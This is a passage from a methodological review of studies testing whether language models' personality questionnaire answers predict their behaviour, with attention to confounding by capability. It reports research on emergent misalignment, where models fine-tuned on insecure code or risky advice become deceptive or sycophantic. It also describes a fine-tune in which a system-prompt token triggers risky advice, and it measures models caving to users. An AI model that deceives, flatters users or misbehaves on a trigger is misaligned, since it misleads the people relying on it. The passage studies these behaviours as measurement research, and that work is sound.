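In these figures, each point of agreeableness adds 20 percentage points of sycophancy, and each point on the capability index subtracts 1. Across all eight models, agreeableness and sycophancy correlate at −0.42, even though the effect of agreeableness is positive.

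With a tolerance of 2 index points, the pairs are A–B, E–F and G–H. The more agreeable models in these pairs score a total of 1.1 points higher on agreeableness and 18 percentage points higher on sycophancy, or about 16 percentage points of sycophancy per point of agreeableness. The estimate now has the right sign and is close to the true value of 20. It is slightly too low because the more agreeable model in each pair is also slightly more capable. A tolerance of 5 adds C–D, which uses all the data but lowers the estimate to about 14. A tolerance of zero leaves no pairs.

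Matching loses data even when every model can be paired, because each pair provides only one difference. A study of 25 models yields at most 12 pairs, and the correlation between their differences would have to reach about 0.55 to be significant, compared with 0.40 for 25 separate models. If only eight pairs meet the tolerance, the correlation would have to reach about 0.67.

Matching also requires overlap: models with different trait scores must exist at the same level of capability. In the example, agreeableness ranges from 3.1 to 4.4, but no two models matched within the tolerance of 2 differ by more than 0.4. Every model that scores above 4 has a capability index of at least 142, and every model that scores below 3.6 has an index of at most 128. We therefore can't tell from these data how a weak but very agreeable model would behave. A regression would still give an estimate, but only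 by extrapolating to a region with no models.

Two models with equal capability scores can still differ in capability. If the score has a reliability of 0.7, the true capabilities of models with identical scores differ, on average, about 55% as much as those of two models picked at random (√(1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.55). Matching therefore doesn't avoid the problem of an imperfect capability score. Matched models can also differ in post-training, so the design best suits someone who is choosing between two equally capable chatbots and only needs to know whether the questionnaire identifies the right one, whatever the reason.

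### Variants of one base model

Variants of one base model have the same pretraining and usually the same number of parameters. If researchers fine-tune the model in several ways and then measure both self-reports and behavior, differences in pretraining cannot explain a correlation between the two. But fine-tuning can damage a model's capability, so they have to check that it has not changed.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built such a check into a benchmark for emergent misalignment, the tendency of models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, to misbehave on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured the change in eight behaviors, including deception and sycophancy. On their scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate of misbehavior.

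For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehavior, so the cause must be the content of the harmful answers, not the prompts or the fine-tuning procedure.

To check capability, they averaged the changes on three benchmarks: science questions, grade-school mathematics and the instruction-following test IFEval. A drop of more than 5 percentage points together with more misbehavior counts as potentially confounded. Averaged over the 13 datasets, two models lost that much:

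| Model | Change in capability (percentage points) | Increase in misbehavior (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | −6.7 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.7 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.0 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.3 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −5.9 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.6 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | +0.2 | 0.001 |

Ministral had both the largest capability loss and the largest increase in misbehavior, so Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its score may reflect lost capability. The effect of such a loss may be small, since misbehavior increased by the same amount in the two smaller Gemma models, although one lost almost 6 points of capability and the other gained 1. Across all eight models, change in capability and increase in misbehavior correlate at about −0.66, but at only −0.24 without Ministral.

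A 5-point drop in the average score is unlikely to be noise, because sampling error in the average change from one fine-tuning run is about 2 points or less for a model that gets about 80% on each benchmark. But the 5-point threshold would miss a real loss of 3 or 4 points, and averaging over 13 datasets can hide a large loss on one of them.

Benchmarks can also miss damage that affects behavior scores. Qwen3 8B's capability score rose by a point, but its share of coherent replies fell by 26.5 percentage points. The behavior scores leave out incoherent replies, so they cover a smaller and possibly unusual part of what the model wrote.

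In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) checked capability more broadly, using eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. They trained variants of one 120-billion-parameter base model on different documents before post-training, then fine-tuned all of them to give risky advice. One variant gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a variant without the special documents. Scores on most of the benchmarks varied little across the variants, so a general loss of capability is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

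Neither study tested whether self-reports predict behavior, but their designs could be used to do so. Researchers could give a trait questionnaire to each fine-tuned model and its control, then check whether the models that differ more from their controls in self-report also differ more in behavior. A positive result would show that the questionnaire detects changes due to training, but not that one trait underlies both the self-description and the behavior, because the training examples might teach them separately.

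### Repeated conditions within one model

When every observation comes from the same model, only things that vary from run to run can be confounds. A high sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, could make both its self-ratings and its choices more erratic. A prompt can also change both.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a special token in the system prompt whenever it gave risky advice. When they later put the token back into the prompt, misbehavior rose sharply. On the TRAIT personality test, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism rose to near the top of the scale, and agreeableness fell. Test scores and behavior changed together in a single model because training had linked both to the token.

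The largest within-model study of self-reports is the one by Kocielnik and colleagues. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on four tasks:

- **Risk-taking:** 20 rounds of the Columbia Card Task.
- **Sycophancy:** 52 moral dilemmas, asked again after the user suggests the opposite answer.
- **Honesty:** 30 knowledge questions, for which the model states its confidence twice.
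- **Implicit bias:** a test of whether the model assigns words to social groups along stereotyped lines.

The researchers compared a Big Five questionnaire with questions based on the theory of planned behavior. According to this theory, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The planned-behavior questions name the task and a strategy, as in "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently". In people, intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47, much more strongly than broad traits do.

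Each task had two strategies, such as relying on independent judgment or deferring to the user when uncertain. Every model answered questions about both under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, for 54 observations. The behavior score measured how well the model's choices matched the strategy in the questions. The model received no instruction to act consistently with its answers.

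In one condition, the questions and the task were part of the same conversation. In the other, they were in separate conversations with the same settings. These are the average within-model correlations, with the best Big Five trait for each task:

| Task | Questions about the behavior, same conversation | Questions about the behavior, separate conversations | Big Five, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
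| Honesty (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Risk-taking (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

Within one conversation, correlations for the specific questions averaged 0.40 on the first three tasks, within the usual range for people. Only 3 of the 88 Big Five correlations were significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three had the expected sign.

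The averages hide large differences between models. Each model's mean correlation over the four tasks ranged from 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The averaging method also gives extra weight to correlations near 1 or −1, so the average for honesty is 0.67, while a plain average of the 11 models' correlations would be 0.53.

The comparison also favors the specific questions. Switching between two strategies changes both the answers to them and the behavior score, whereas the Big Five statements stayed the same throughout. A model's Big Five scores changed little between settings, and the changes were mostly noise. The scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10 between matched runs in the two conditions. Such scores can hardly predict behavior in another conversation, even if the trait matters. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is asymmetric, but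 regard the specific wording as what they are testing. Noise also doesn't fully explain the result, because openness scores became much more repeatable (0.61) when the researchers assigned personas, yet still did not predict behavior.

### How the questions change the behavior

Much of the correlation within one conversation comes from priming, in which the questions influence what the model does next. The models gave in to the user in 0% of the dilemmas after questions about independent judgment and 43% after questions about deferring, compared with 55% in a separate conversation with no questions beforehand. In the card game, they turned over 8.1 cards after questions about avoiding losses and 18.9 after questions about seeking gains, compared with 8.9 in a separate conversation.

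Even the Big Five questionnaire changed behavior, although it mentions none of the tasks. When it came before the task, the models gave in to the user only 17% of the time and turned over 13.2 cards on average. A study that puts the questionnaire and the task in one conversation may therefore measure behavior that the model would not otherwise show.

Priming also splits the observations into two separate clusters, one for each strategy, in every task except the card game. The correlation in those tasks mostly reflects the difference between the clusters, much as pooling base and instruction-tuned models can create a correlation from two group averages. Only the card game shows a gradual relation among runs with the same strategy.

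The researchers tried to isolate this relation by subtracting each model's results under one strategy from its results under the other, at the same settings. The differences in self-report and behavior correlated at 0.46 for the card game, but there was almost no correlation for sycophancy (−0.02). This analysis pooled 297 differences from all 11 models, which makes instruction following a confound again. A model that responds strongly to any prompt would show large differences in both measures, which may explain part of the 0.46 correlation.

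### What survives separate conversations

The correlation for sycophancy disappeared because the models' behavior changed. Their answers to the questions stayed fairly similar between the two conditions (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophancy did not (−0.02). In three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pattern of sycophancy almost completely reversed, with correlations of about −0.9.

Three models account for most of the 0.53 correlation for honesty. In separate conversations, the correlation was 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, while seven other models had correlations of 0.15 or lower. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a significantly positive correlation.

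Even a correlation near 1 means less here than it seems to, because the task in the separate conversation mentions no strategy, so the same behavior apparently counts toward both strategies. Suppose a model rates independent judgment at 6 out of 7 and deferring at 2, and then gives in to 10% of users. Its behavior matches the first strategy at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, so self-report and behavior correlate almost perfectly. If it gave in to 90% of users, the correlation would be close to −1. The 54 observations would then amount to a single comparison of whether the model follows the strategy it prefers.

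This scoring could explain the negative correlation on implicit bias. The models hardly changed their behavior on this task, regardless of the questions. If they endorse unbiased sorting and then sort words by stereotype anyway, their stated intention is high for the strategy they fail to follow, and the correlation is negative. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the correlation to a pattern in people, whose efforts to suppress a bias can go along with more of it. However, the models' failure to do what they say they will does not imply that stronger intentions go with more bias.

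### Splitting within-model from between-model effects

The researchers also estimated within-model and between-model effects in a single regression:

behavior = constant + b₁ × (self-report in this run − model's average self-report) + b₂ × (model's average self-report) + error

The coefficient b₁ shows whether a model behaves differently in runs where it describes itself differently, and b₂ shows whether models with higher average self-reports behave differently on average. Fixed differences between models, including their general capability, can affect b₂ but cannot produce a nonzero b₁.

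The between-model and within-model coefficients can have opposite signs. Suppose one model rates its intention to defer at 2 in one run and 3 in another, and gives in to 60% and 70% of users in those runs. A second model rates it at 5 and 6 and gives in to 20% and 30%. Within each model, a one-point higher rating goes with 10 percentage points more sycophancy. Yet the model with the higher ratings gives in far less often, so a buyer who used the questionnaire to avoid a sycophantic model would choose the more sycophantic one. A strong within-model correlation therefore doesn't show that a questionnaire ranks models correctly.

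For the questions about specific strategies, b₂ isn't very informative about ranking either. A model's average covers two strategies that are opposites in every task except honesty. Agreement with both mostly reflects a general tendency to agree, the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found in personality questionnaires. In separate conversations, averaging the behavior scores for opposite strategies also removes the differences between models. A model that gives in to 10% of users scores 0.9 and 0.1, and one that gives in to 90% scores 0.1 and 0.9, so both average 0.5 and b₂ has to be zero. The published separate-conversation estimates for sycophancy, risk-taking and implicit bias are all 0.00.

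The Big Five results are more informative about ranking, because they relate a model's average trait scores to its behavior in three of the four tasks and to a calibration score in the fourth. The within-model coefficients were all between −0.05 and 0.05. Two of the eight between-model coefficients were significant. Models with higher neuroticism scores turned over fewer cards (0.63 in the direction psychologists would expect). Models with higher openness scores showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what psychologists would expect.

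Capability could affect both of these results, and the study did not adjust for it. In this version of the card game, a loss card also wipes out the round's earlier gains, and turning over about 8 cards per round earns the most points on average. The models averaged 13.2 cards after the Big Five questionnaire, so turning over fewer was often better play as well as more cautious.

Tosato and colleagues found that larger models report less neuroticism. If that also holds for these 11 models, and the stronger ones play better, capability would lower both neuroticism and the number of cards. That would make the correlation between the two more positive, so capability is more likely to have hidden part of the link between neuroticism and caution than to have created it. But the researchers didn't measure how capability relates to neuroticism or to the number of cards, and 11 models are too few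 to estimate either relation well.

Kocielnik and colleagues describe self-reports as a useful tool for choosing between models, but one significant Big Five result in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction are thin support for that. A proper test would need many more models, a capability score for each, and behavior measured in a conversation that doesn't contain the questionnaire.

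## What the questionnaire-behavior studies show when capability is considered

Most of the evidence that language models' self-reports fail to predict their behavior comes from three studies. Han and colleagues used human personality questionnaires, Contreras used one written for chatbots, and *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared questionnaire answers with replies to real users' questions. None of the three adjusts for general capability. This is a serious gap only for results that compare models with one another, and many of the best-known figures do not make that comparison.

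### Where the 24% and 52% come from

Han and colleagues tested 18 models: six base models with up to 8 billion parameters, their instruction-tuned versions, and six larger tuned models such as Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model answered two questionnaires 27 times, under three short system prompts and three temperatures. The questionnaires covered the Big Five traits and self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals).

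The questionnaires separated base from tuned models fairly well. For each standard deviation increase in a trait, the odds that a model was tuned rose by a factor of about 4.4 for openness and 2.1 for agreeableness, and fell by a factor of 3.3 for neuroticism. The behavioral tests used only the 12 tuned models, so mixing base and tuned models cannot explain those results.

Those tests were the card game, the moral dilemmas for sycophancy, a word-sorting task for stereotyping, and two honesty scores. One honesty score measures overconfidence on factual questions, half of which involve invented people or things. The other measures whether a model gives the same confidence when asked again. For most pairs of trait and task, research on people predicts the direction of the relationship. For example, agreeable people should take fewer risks and conform more.

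About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those were in the expected direction, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. Han and colleagues therefore conclude in their ICML 2026 summary that self-reports rarely predict behavior.

The two percentages are averages from the bottom rows of an appendix table, and they seem to come from separate regressions for each model. The body of the table pools models into five groups, which gives 25 coefficients per trait, so shares calculated from those coefficients would be multiples of 4%. The share of significant results for openness is 31.7%, or 19 out of 60, and 60 is 12 models times five tasks. Converting the other shares in the same way gives 84 significant estimates out of 350, of which 44 had the expected direction, and these counts reproduce the 24% and the 52%.

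If so, general capability cannot have created or hidden these results, because it was constant within each regression. But the regressions also provide very little evidence about whether a questionnaire can rank models. As Kocielnik and colleagues point out, the questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations that shared only their settings. The regressions then removed most of the average effect of temperature and system prompt. The remaining variation is largely random, so there is little reason for one run of the questionnaire to be related to one run of the task. This analysis should give a result close to chance even if agreeable models are more sycophantic than disagreeable ones.

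Chance alone should make only about 5% of the estimates significant, so the 24% still needs explaining. The significant estimates were evenly split between the expected and opposite directions, which suggests that the tests understated the uncertainty, perhaps because particular combinations of prompt and temperature affected both scores. Agreeableness did best, with 12 of 16 significant estimates in the expected direction. Guessing would do that well about 4% of the time for a single trait, but more often for the best of six.

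### Why some larger models did better

Agreement with the human pattern was 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. These figures count all estimates with a predicted direction, whether or not they were statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with 28 predictions per model, so 82% would be 23 out of 28.

Agreement between questionnaire answers and behavior did not simply rise with model size. Han and colleagues' averages for each trait imply about 54% agreement across all 12 models, and about 48% when Claude, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B are excluded. The remaining nine include Llama 3.1 405B, which has more parameters than the Qwen model. Larger models may still describe themselves better, in which case capability would be a moderator, which is possible even within one model.

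Better instruction following is a weaker explanation. One system prompt was empty and the others were "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". None describes a trait, so following them more closely would not make a model's runs resemble human psychology. It might reduce noise by producing cleaner answers, but the study did not measure instruction following, so this cannot be checked.

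The remaining explanation is chance. If each of the 28 directions were an independent coin flip, a model would reach 68% about 4% of the time, so one such result among 12 models is unremarkable. A model would reach 82% only about once in 2,200 times. But the directions are not independent. In tuned models' answers, the desirable traits tend to rise and fall together, so one accidental association with a task can determine most of that task's directions. If the 28 directions carry only as much information as ten independent ones, about half of studies with 12 models would include at least one model that reached 80% by chance.

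The result for Qwen3 235B also replicated poorly. When Kocielnik and colleagues tested the model again with the Big Five, at most three of its eight correlations were significant, because there were only three significant correlations in total among all 11 models. Large models may still describe themselves somewhat better, but these percentages are poor evidence that they do.

### The coefficients that pool several models

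Each coefficient in the body of the table combines runs from several models, so capability can confound it. For all 12 models together, nine of 30 coefficients are significant, with no consistent tendency toward the human pattern.

The six large models come closest to that pattern. Among them, higher self-reported agreeableness was significantly associated with less overconfidence, more consistent confidence and more sycophancy, as expected. Differences in capability could easily explain much of this. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models rate themselves as more agreeable. A model that knows more is less overconfident at any given level of stated confidence. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were more sycophantic on the safety benchmarks they examined.

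A benchmark score for each model would be easy to add as a control, but with only six models, a partial correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Running each model more times does not lower that threshold.

Response bias could also explain a correlation between questionnaire and card game scores. A model answers with a number in both, so a preference for high numbers could raise both scores. Meyer and colleagues found that such biases were larger on risk measures than on personality questionnaires (0.51 against 0.30 on average). But a model's bias was less similar between questionnaires and tasks than within either, which limits the size of the correlation it could create.

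### Personas that changed only the self-reports

Han and colleagues also assigned personas built from trait keywords, in three prompt styles, and tested whether a model's scores predicted whether it had received one. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received the agreeable persona by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. The largest sycophancy coefficient in any prompt style was 0.32, a factor of about 1.4. A persona of high self-regulation likewise changed the self-reports but not the number of cards turned over.

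These regressions controlled for which model gave the answers, so differences in capability between models don't explain the result. A general failure to follow instructions doesn't explain it either, because the same models adopted the persona on the questionnaire. Some models could still have given in more and others less, which the pooled analysis would not show.

The result seems to conflict with the study by Shah and colleagues, in which agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of 13 models. They gave their characters full descriptions instead of keywords, and their models replied freely to opinions instead of answering yes or no to a dilemma. Either difference could explain the conflict. They also counted a character as sycophantic if it simply shared the user's opinion.

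### A questionnaire written for chatbots

Contreras's main result does compare models with one another, so capability matters there. The questionnaire's 300 statements and scenarios describe habits such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. A factor analysis of the 240 direct statements produced five traits, which are measured by 100 of those statements. To measure behavior, the study had each of the 25 models answer 20 everyday requests five times. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies. Three language models rated the full set, except that each skipped replies from its own developer's models.

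| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | The same, corrected for unreliability | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

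People and model judges agreed reasonably well, so the replies differ in ways that observers notice. Self-reports mostly did not reflect those differences. Verbosity is the partial exception, but its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The correction in the third column deals with noise in the ratings. Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into random halves and correlated the halves across models. A standard formula then gives the reliability of the full set:

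reliability = 2 × r / (1 + r)

For guardedness, a correlation of about 0.45 between halves gives a reliability of 0.62. The observed correlation is then divided by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities:

−0.14 / √(0.975 × 0.62) = −0.18

Noisy ratings therefore don't explain the failure for guardedness. But the correction only enlarges an existing correlation, so it cannot recover a link that capability has canceled out. It also treats every stable pattern in the self-reports as part of the trait, including a habit of agreeing.

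### One-sided scales

That habit probably matters here. Contreras wrote about half of the statements in reverse, but item selection removed that balance. According to the published scoring key, agreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness or 26 deference statements lowers the score, and agreeing with any of the 16 guardedness or 10 boldness statements raises it. Contreras also advises treating verbosity as a scale with statements in only one direction. Response bias then enters these scores in full, according to the formula from Meyer and colleagues.

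Gemma 3 27B's profile looks more like a habit of agreeing than a personality. It had the lowest responsiveness score of all 25 models (1.49) and the highest verbosity score (4.35). But its raw average on the responsiveness statements was 4.51, so it agreed strongly with both sets. One set includes a statement about not introducing new topics unless the user asks, and the other includes "I mention related topics the user hasn't asked about".

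If only 20% of the variance in a self-report score reflected the trait and the rest were response bias unrelated to behavior, a true correlation of 0.40 would shrink to 0.40 × √0.20, or 0.18. Human ratings with a reliability of 0.5 would shrink it further, to 0.13, close to the observed average of 0.09.

Another problem with the deference scale is that a model gets a low score by agreeing with statements such as "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question", which almost any well-trained assistant would accept. All 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98. The human raters instead assessed whether the model deferred to the user in its reply rather than offering its own judgment, so a correlation near zero is unsurprising.

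Even so, response bias can't be the full explanation. Contreras also measured the 12 tendencies that the statements were originally meant to cover, using 60 scenarios in which the model picks one of four replies. The scenario scores were unrelated to the scores from the direct statements on the same tendencies (average correlation −0.07), although the direct statements for each tendency were roughly balanced. If two kinds of self-report rank the models differently, at least one of them will poorly predict how the models rank in behavior.

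### Why the model judges agreed with the self-reports

On responsiveness, self-reports were much closer to the model judges' ratings than to people's. The difference is significant on its own (p = 0.04) but would not be after correcting for testing five traits.

Contreras checked whether style alone explained the agreement between the judges and the self-reports. Adjusting for reply length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the self-reports' correlation with the judges from 0.53 to 0.67, and with people from 0.18 to 0.30, which was still not significant. So these features do not explain the agreement. They are poor proxies for capability, though, because a capable model can respond well to a user's situation in a short, plain reply.

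For capability alone to produce the 0.53 correlation, it would have to correlate at about 0.73 with both the self-reports and the judges' ratings, which is high but conceivable. Models that reject more of the 29 statements get higher responsiveness scores, and more capable models may be less inclined to agree with everything. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, proprietary models showed less response bias.

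Contreras's single-factor test is only weak evidence against capability being the sole link between self-reports and human ratings. The correlation between the two was 0.14 below the minimum that a single shared cause would imply, but the confidence interval ran from 0.36 below that minimum to 0.07 above it.

### Could capability be hiding a link?

Contreras does not control for capability. The closest analysis found no significant difference in self-reports between size tiers, but it did not relate size to behavior. Capability could therefore still be masking a stronger relationship between self-reports and behavior than the average of 0.09.

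Capability is unlikely to be masking a stronger link for responsiveness. More capable models probably get better ratings from people, as they do in Chatbot Arena. If they also score higher on the questionnaire's measure of responsiveness, capability inflates the observed correlation of 0.18, and the true link is weaker.

Guardedness is a better candidate, because a capable model might describe itself as careful but engage fully with ordinary requests. Suppose that self-reports and human ratings correlate at 0.40 among equally capable models. Capability would need to correlate at about 0.62 with one measure and −0.62 with the other to produce the observed −0.14. Since the human ratings have a reliability of 0.62, they cannot correlate above 0.79 with anything, so the underlying correlation between capability and guarded behavior would have to be nearly −0.8, which is possible but a lot to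 assume without evidence.

Contreras has published the self-reports and ratings, so testing this requires only a capability score for each of the 25 models. For each trait, a researcher would correlate that score with the self-reports and with the human ratings, then calculate the partial correlation between self-reports and ratings, controlling for capability. If either capability correlation is near zero, masking can't explain the result for that trait, unless the capability scores are inaccurate. If both are large and have opposite signs, the study is worth repeating with more models and a balanced questionnaire.

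Instruction following is less of a concern for the questionnaire itself, because every model gave valid answers more than 99.8% of the time, so missing answers did not distort the sample. The study has no separate measure of how well the models follow more demanding instructions.

### Replies to real users' questions

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* instead compares profiles within each model. It covers eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The questionnaires measure the Big Five and ten basic values, such as benevolence and power.

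The behavior measure uses 104 questions from chat logs and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing a value if people who hold that value tended to identify with the reply (a correlation of at least 0.30). To rank each model's values without asking the model about itself, the researchers calculated the probability it assigns to each reply, then averaged the log probabilities of the replies that express each value.

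Two questionnaires on the same values gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. Correlations between questionnaire scores and reply probabilities were much lower, at 0.31 and 0.28 for values and 0.26 and 0.11 for personality traits. The test material does not fully explain this gap, because people's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with. But the measure uses prewritten replies, which may differ from what a model would write itself.

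Capability cannot confound a correlation across one model's own values, but it may affect the correlation's strength. For values, the larger model had the higher correlation in all four families on both questionnaires. On the longer questionnaire, the larger models averaged 0.44 and the smaller ones 0.18. Four out of four would happen by chance once in 16 times, so this is only weak evidence. The personality results don't support the pattern, since the larger model had the higher correlation in only two families. Those correlations are also very noisy, ranging from −0.80 to 0.90, because each is based on only five traits.

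A high within-model correlation would not show that questionnaires can distinguish between models. If all eight models ranked benevolence first and power last on both measures, every within-model correlation would be high even though the questionnaire revealed no differences between them.

The study's most useful experiment tested whether models recognize what a statement measures. The researchers rewrote 84 statements to make this less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the Big Five questionnaire, the trait a statement measures explained 49% of the variance in a model's answers before the rewrite and 24% after. The answers also agreed better with the reply probabilities, for both values and traits. Part of the models' consistency therefore came from recognizing the trait.

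Instruction tuning seems to strengthen this effect. In four pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the corresponding share for values from 42% to 61% with the original wording, but left it at about 45% with the less obvious wording. With so few pairs, the result is only suggestive (p = 0.06).

Personas again changed questionnaire answers more convincingly than they changed behavior. When the researchers assigned the models a gender, age, political orientation or level of education, answers to the longer values questionnaire shifted in roughly the same direction as real differences between people (an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match). The average for reply probabilities was −0.03. Their similarity was −0.59 for male personas and 0.62 for female ones, and −0.69 for right-wing personas and 0.65 for left-wing ones. These opposite signs would arise if almost any persona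 shifted the replies in the same direction.

### Controls in the main studies

In the table, "not needed" marks comparisons within one model, which fixed differences in capability cannot confound.

| Study | Models | What the analysis compares | Capability control | Instruction-following control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, separate regressions | 12 | Runs of one model | Not needed | None | 24% of associations significant, 52% of those in the expected direction |
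| Han and colleagues, pooled regressions | 12 | Runs of several models together | None, apart from grouping by size | None | 9 of 30 coefficients significant, in mixed directions |
| Contreras | 25 | Different models | None | None, but nearly all answers were valid | Average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings |
| *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* | 8 | Values or traits within one model | Not needed | None | Average correlations of 0.11 to 0.31 |
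| Kocielnik and colleagues, within models | 11 | Runs of one model | Not needed | None | 0.40 on three tasks for specific questions in the same conversation, near zero for the Big Five |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, between models | 11 | Different models | None | None | 2 of 8 Big Five coefficients significant, one in the expected direction |
| Shah and colleagues | 13 | Personas within one model | Not needed | None | Positive and significant in 9 models |
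| Meyer and colleagues | 56 | Different models, with no test of whether questionnaires predict behavior | Size related to response bias only | Open models restricted to valid answers | Response bias accounts for 81–90% of Big Five variance |
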